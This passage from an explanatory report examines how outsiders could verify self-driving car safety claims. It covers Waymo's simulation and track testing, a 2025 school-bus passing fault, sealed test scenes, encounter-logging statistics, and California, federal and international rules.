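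Oddly, the paper itself uses disengagements to show how far self-driving cars still had to go. It compares a leading company's 2021 rate of one disengagement per 50,000 miles with human drivers' rate of one crash per 530,000 miles, though it acknowledges that critics consider disengagement rates biased. The Phoenix replays suggest that very few disengagements would have ended in a crash.

### Generated crashes

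Other researchers use generative software to invent whole crash scenes, but the software may learn to cause crashes in ways that people don't. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tests for this with a generator called CrashSim. In real crashes, a driver usually has some intention, notices the risk, and then tries to escape it, so the car brakes harder as the collision approaches. CrashSim's drivers did this too, but in two earlier generators, LD-scene and Strive, the other car mostly kept accelerating into the conflict.

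A car that scores badly against drivers who speed up toward it may still handle drivers who brake too late well. If engineers tuned their software to scenes with drivers who speed up, the car might swerve away from people who were about to stop.

More realistic braking makes generated crashes a better test of emergency responses, but they still don't test edge cases, because the generator's standard for a realistic crash comes from past crashes. A convincing generated image of something strange, such as a skateboarder lying on his board, would test whether the car recognizes it. To test what the car does next, the scene also has to respond realistically when the car stops or steers around him, and there are few recordings of real skateboarders in that position to compare it with.

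### Do good scores predict good driving?

Waymo checks its simulator against a test track before each launch of driverless service. Staff reproduce about 70 of the scenarios on the track with the same software and a safety driver, who lets the car continue even if it is about to hit something. To pass, the simulator must predict at least as many collisions as happen on the track. In most of the scenarios, the simulated car must also be at least as far along as the real one at every moment, which means the simulation doesn't overstate how well the car brakes.

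These checks are sensible but have gaps. Seventy scenarios are about 0.5% of the San Francisco and Phoenix set, and they include only soft targets such as mannequins, because crashing two real cars at speed would be dangerous. Comparing total collisions also allows errors to cancel out. If five scenarios ended in collisions, the simulator could match that total by predicting collisions in five other scenarios.

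Repeatability is less of a problem. Waymo ran the full evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score for a group of scenarios nearly always changed by 1.5% or less. However, repeated runs can't reveal an error that occurs in the simulator every time.

Crash data from public roads offer a broader check on the test results. The 2022 results suggested that Waymo's software would prevent most serious injuries in conflicts that other people started, and by June 2026 its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. The similarity between the two percentages is partly a coincidence, because they measure different things and the software has changed a lot. Still, both suggest large reductions in serious injuries, which is some evidence that the tests measured a real ability.

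The school bus failure of 2025 is evidence that faults can get through testing. Kusano and colleagues describe another kind of test, in which Waymo runs new software through large volumes of old driving data, partly to find situations that the previous version handled correctly and the new one doesn't. An update that makes cars drive past school buses is an example of such a fault. If Waymo still ran these tests in 2025, they either missed the fault or didn't stop it from reaching the fleet.

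One possible reason is that the recordings contained too few stopped buses. Another is that the test scored collisions, and there were none. It may also matter that a recorded bus doesn't react to the simulated car. In any case, the cars' good results in conflicts with other road users didn't carry over to waiting for a stopped bus.

### What a scenario list leaves out

All these methods are limited to what somebody has thought of, recorded or built into a simulator. Testers can still measure how much a scenario list is missing.

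Before its San Francisco and Phoenix launch, Waymo checked its scenario list against conflicts from its own driving. Engineers had built the list from combinations of road users and manoeuvres, national crash records and years of Waymo's driving. Reviewers took 419 takeovers in which another road user had started a conflict and a replay without the takeover ended in a collision. The list didn't cover 106 of these conflicts, or 25%. Allowing for chance, the true share was probably between 21% and 30%.

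Of the 106 missing events, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. These are variations on a familiar maneuver, and a few dozen extra scenarios might cover most of them. The other 60 missing events still make up 14% of all the events reviewed.

Waymo added scenarios for what it had missed, and Kusano and colleagues write that this process "converges" on a representative set. One review can't show convergence. If only 20 of the next 419 events weren't on the list, the list would be getting closer to complete, but if another 100 weren't, Waymo would be finding new kinds of conflict as fast as before, much as a Good–Turing estimate can stay high while the total number of disengagements falls. Repeating the test takes little extra work because safety drivers supply new events anyway, and its results would be more informative about the long tail than the disengagement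 rate is.

#### Scenes the engineers haven't seen

If every missed event is added to the list, a rising score may partly reflect practice on the same scenarios, since Waymo's engineers can run them on individual software changes during development. Because of this risk, Schwall and colleagues ran their replays with the software that was in the cars at the time of each takeover. Newer software had been improved using lessons from those same takeovers, so its results could be misleading.

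Machine learning researchers deal with this by holding out some of their data. A company could do the same by sealing part of each year's unusual events before its engineers see them, then running old and new software on both parts. In this invented example, the figures are the shares of scenes that each version handles correctly:

| | Scenes the engineers worked on | Sealed scenes |
|---|---|---|
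| Last year's software | 80% | 70% |
| This year's software, if the fixes were specific | 95% | 72% |
| This year's software, if the fixes were general | 95% | 88% |

In both cases, the company could truthfully announce that its cars now handle 95% of the difficult scenes on its list. Only the sealed scenes show whether the cars also improved on other scenes. Of the methods here, using sealed scenes comes closest to testing Waymo's implied claim that its cars would do better in rare situations they hadn't yet met.

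A few hundred sealed scenes may be enough, because both software versions face the same ones. If the new version raises the success rate on 200 scenes from 70% to 72%, it handles four more scenes overall. That could easily be luck if it fixed 24 scenes and failed in 20 that the old version had handled. An increase to 88%, with 40 scenes fixed and four newly failed, would be very hard to explain by luck.

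Which scenes a company seals from its engineers matters more than how many it seals. If engineers have worked on the flashing yellow arrow in Mesa and the sealed scenes are further versions of the same left turn, a good score shows only that the fix covers small changes. The test is harder if the company seals whole kinds of situation, or every scene from a city where its cars haven't yet driven. Once engineers have studied the failures in sealed scenes, those scenes belong with the ones they have worked on, and the company needs to seal new ones.

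Both methods can use only events that somebody recognized as difficult. Waymo's 419 events all began with a safety driver taking over and ended in a simulated collision. If a car drove between the cones into a closed lane with nobody in it, the replay would show no collision, and the reviewers would never have looked for the event on the list.

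## What would an outsider need to see to verify the claim?

Most of the tests in the previous section need the company's software, recordings or simulator, so outsiders can't run them without its help. A regulator or researcher could learn a lot from a simpler record of how often the cars met each kind of situation, what happened each time, and which software was driving. Stopped school buses make a good trial case because cars meet them often enough to give a clear answer, though they aren't edge cases. If this method fails on school buses, it is unlikely to work for rarer situations, such as a man climbing out of a canvas bag.

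### A test for school buses

The tester has to decide which situations count before she sees any results. Otherwise, she or the company could pick out whatever happened to improve. If each kind of situation has a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck, and she compares 20 kinds, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to improve even if nothing has really changed. She could, for example, count a school bus encounter whenever the car comes within 50 metres of a bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out, on a road where the law requires the car to stop. Nobody can list every rare situation, so her list should include a category for anything else that made the car brake hard, stop for a long time or ask for help.

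The company then logs every encounter, even uneventful ones. It can't rely only on what the cars detected, because a car that fails to recognize a bus may drive past it and log nothing. Suppose the log shows 3,000 encounters and no illegal passes, but the cars missed another 150 buses and passed 15 of them illegally. The true failure rate is then 15 in 3,150, or 0.48%, not zero. Where school buses carry GPS trackers and stop-arm cameras, the tester can compare a sample of the buses' stops with the cars' positions and check that each encounter is in the log.

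For each encounter with a school bus, the log should record what the car did until the bus folded its stop arm. Recording only whether the car stopped isn't enough, since some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on. The log should distinguish cars that waited until the arm folded from those that left early, never stopped, or waited only because a person intervened.

An outsider would need a record of every takeover and every request for remote assistance, with the reason for each. Suppose the cars get through 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass, but staff helped in 100 of them. The cars and staff together have a perfect record, but the software alone might have failed in anywhere from none to 100 of the encounters, or up to 3.3%. The outsider would need the reasons, or a replay, to narrow that range.

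The log also needs to include the software version, because a failure rate that combines versions can hide a high failure rate in one of them. If an old version handles 27,000 encounters without failing and a new one fails in 30 out of 3,000, the overall failure rate is 0.1%, but the cars now on the road fail in 1% of encounters.

A tester needs results from the same streets at the same times of day to compare two software versions fairly. A company can provide these by sending an update to a randomly chosen half of its cars and updating the rest a few weeks later. It shouldn't delay fixing a known danger, but even an urgent fix takes time to reach a whole fleet. Waymo's school bus fix in November 2025 took 12 days to roll out, so cars with and without it were probably driving past the same schools that month. Logs from those days could be used to measure how much difference it made.

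Road logs will contain few encounters with any rare situation, so the tester also needs sealed scenes like those in the previous section. For school buses, these might include a bus half hidden by a truck, or a bus driver who waves the car past. An outside body should choose the scenes and keep them secret until the test.

### How many encounters are enough?

By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the cars fail less than 0.1% of the time. But a test that allows no failures is hard on good cars. A fleet that fails only 0.01% of the time, ten times better than the limit, would still fail the test about one time in four. A longer test can allow a few failures and give the same confidence:

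| Illegal passes allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a fleet with a 0.01% failure rate passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |
| 4 | 9,200 | over 99% |

The tester must choose a row in advance. If a company could restart the test after every illegal pass, a fleet that fails exactly 0.1% of the time would have a better than even chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure within 14 attempts.

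These numbers also hold only if the encounters are independent. Suppose the 3,000 encounters came from 300 bus stops, ten at each, and results at the same stop had a correlation of 0.1. They would then provide as much information as about 1,600 independent encounters, and the limit would rise to 0.19%.

Waymo could collect this much data quickly. Its cars drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, or almost 4 million a week. If they met a stopped school bus every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), they would have 3,000 encounters in less than a week of school term. At one every 20,000 miles, reaching 3,000 would take about four months.

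New companies have far less data. According to Covington, a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can enter driverless commercial service in California. If it meets a school bus every 1,000 miles, that minimum gives 100 encounters. At best, 100 encounters can show that the failure rate is below 3%.

Even a 0.1% limit isn't especially strict. At 4,000 encounters a week, a fleet that just met it would illegally pass about four school buses a week.

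Encounter counts can also show whether a repair worked. Suppose the cars illegally passed 20 buses in 8,000 encounters before a repair and five in 10,000 after it. The failure rate would have fallen from 0.25% to 0.05%, a drop of 80%, with a 95% range from about 45% to 94%. The repair would clearly have helped, but the cars would still narrowly miss the 0.1% standard, because the table allows only four illegal passes in 10,000 encounters. Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation for its 2025 repair, because the number of encounters isn't public.

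The best human rate to compare with these would come from the same bus stops. The tester could watch full recordings from the buses' cameras and work out what share of human drivers passed illegally, since a count of illegal passes per bus leaves out the drivers who stopped. She should count only the first car to reach the bus in each lane, because the cars behind it must stop if it does, and apply the same rule to driverless cars. If 30 of 3,000 human drivers passed illegally, the human rate would be 1%, with a range from about 0.7% to 1.4%. Driverless cars that met the 0.1% standard would then be much less likely than the average human driver to pass illegally.

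### Who has the data?

| Data | Who has it now |
|---|---|
| Federal crash reports, recall filings, Waymo's total driverless miles | The public |
| Police notices of traffic violations, descriptions of safety cases, answers to regulators' questions about incidents | Regulators and the company |
| Number of encounters, the outcome of each, requests for remote assistance and their reasons, full test results | The company |

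Regulators can ask for more than they routinely receive. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's 2026 rules for commercial services, lets the department tell a company to identify every incident of a given type, with video, location and software version. For school buses, this could produce a list of all known illegal passes. The regular reports don't include the number of encounters with school buses, but the rules don't limit what the department may ask about an incident, so it could try asking for that number too.

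Robotaxi companies also report every quarter to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. According to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), those reports contain aggregated, anonymized information on subjects such as pick-up points, wheelchair access and mileage. They wouldn't help an outsider check how robotaxis handle school buses.

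California's DMV considered requiring a monthly disengagement report that would have collected much more data from test cars, but dropped it. The report's text appears in *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a late draft of the department's testing rules. Companies would have had to give the software version and cause of each disengagement. For driverless cars, they would also have had to report when remote staff stepped in, even if the car hadn't signaled for help.

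The first reason companies resist such reports is the work involved. Commenters told the California DMV that disengagement reports could be burdensome and fill up with routine events unrelated to safety. This objection is weaker for counts of encounters, because software can do most of the counting. Waymo traced its school bus fault to a particular car, and Tesla counted encounters with trams for its European dossier. A quarterly table covering 20 kinds of situation, six outcomes and three software versions would contain only 360 numbers.

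Companies also worry about confidentiality. According to Covington, commenters objected to outside experts seeing their safety cases, and the DMV replied that contracts would require the experts to keep them confidential. The same arrangement could cover encounter logs. Competitors could learn little about how the software works from totals for each city, but they could learn which situations a company's cars have trouble with, so it may be reasonable to publish the totals after a delay. Video of children at bus stops should stay private in any case, but an auditor could check a sample.

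Some companies fairly complained that disengagement rates lacked context. Counts of how often their cars encountered rare situations would provide much of it. A company that logged its failures carefully could still look worse than one that logged them carelessly, so the tester would need to check the logs against records from the school buses.

### What a safety case adds

The company still has to explain, in a safety case, why the numbers in its logs show that the cars are safe enough. The safety case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide this explanation into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the company breaks it into narrower claims that evidence can support or refute. A narrow claim might be that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000. The evidence would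 be 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass, and the argument would be the rule of three, a statistical rule by which that record gives about 95% confidence in the claim.

That argument works only if the log is complete and the encounters are typical, so the safety case has to justify both assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing down the reasons to doubt each claim, which they call defeaters. For example, ten illegal passes in 3,000 encounters would contradict the claim, while evidence that the log omits unrecognized buses would weaken the support for it. They also suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim.

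A safety case can fail if the people who write it overlook a hazard, test too little or let personal bias affect their judgement. The Waymo fault would have been easy to overlook because it arose from a feature meant to keep the cars out of a bus's way.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as a standard that sets high-level objectives without specifying exactly how to show that a product meets them. This makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but each company still has to choose a limit, such as 0.1%, and defend it, so two companies could follow the standard with limits that differ by a factor of ten.

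California now requires a safety case from companies that apply for a permit. Federal safety self-assessments have been voluntary for nearly a decade, and Covington writes that companies tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products. Commenters objected that California's requirement went beyond UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the DMV kept it.

However, companies only have to submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and a description of its evidence. The California DMV explained that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". It also declined to prescribe a standard, because no single one covers all of automated driving. The department can ask for more information when it has doubts, and it will need to, because a reviewer who reads that a company tested its cars extensively around school buses can't tell whether that means 30 encounters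 or 30,000.

Software updates are a bigger gap. A company with a deployment permit must submit an updated description before changes such as adding an area or vehicle model, but not before a software update. The DMV expects companies to keep refining their safety cases, but an update like the one that made Waymo's cars pass school buses wouldn't by itself require a new application.

### Rules that could supply the missing data

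California's governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies will have to record how they respond to crashes, stuck cars, fleet-wide failures and requests from emergency services. They must send these records to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each company. Companies will also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions in their own plans, which should help in a blackout. But the law doesn't require them to count encounters with school buses or anything else.

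An earlier version of the law would have supplied some of the missing data by requiring monthly public figures on incidents in which remote assistants, remote drivers or technicians exercised control, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The signed law doesn't include that requirement. In 2024 Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 3061, that would have required companies to report every traffic violation and disengagement.

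NHTSA is planning performance standards that could come closer to the school bus test. Its agenda, quoted by the law firm Sidley, describes tests of specific driving skills that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and metrics to track safety outcomes for each skill. The agency would first issue an advance notice asking for comments, and then propose a rule. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) described that notice as still forthcoming on 5 November, so a binding standard is probably years away. Repeatable tests also let companies prepare for the exact scenes. NHTSA could avoid this by publishing how it generates the scenes but keeping the scenes themselves secret.

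A United Nations working group has drafted a global regulation for automated driving, which includes a safety case and monitoring of cars in service. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft to help it decide the US position (NHTSA, 2026). Even if the United Nations adopted it, the regulation wouldn't bind American companies unless NHTSA also wrote a US rule.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. The act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than average human driving. The detailed regulations could require companies to count how often their cars encounter rare situations. Without those counts, regulators would struggle to show that a car stops for school crossing patrols as reliably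 as a careful driver.
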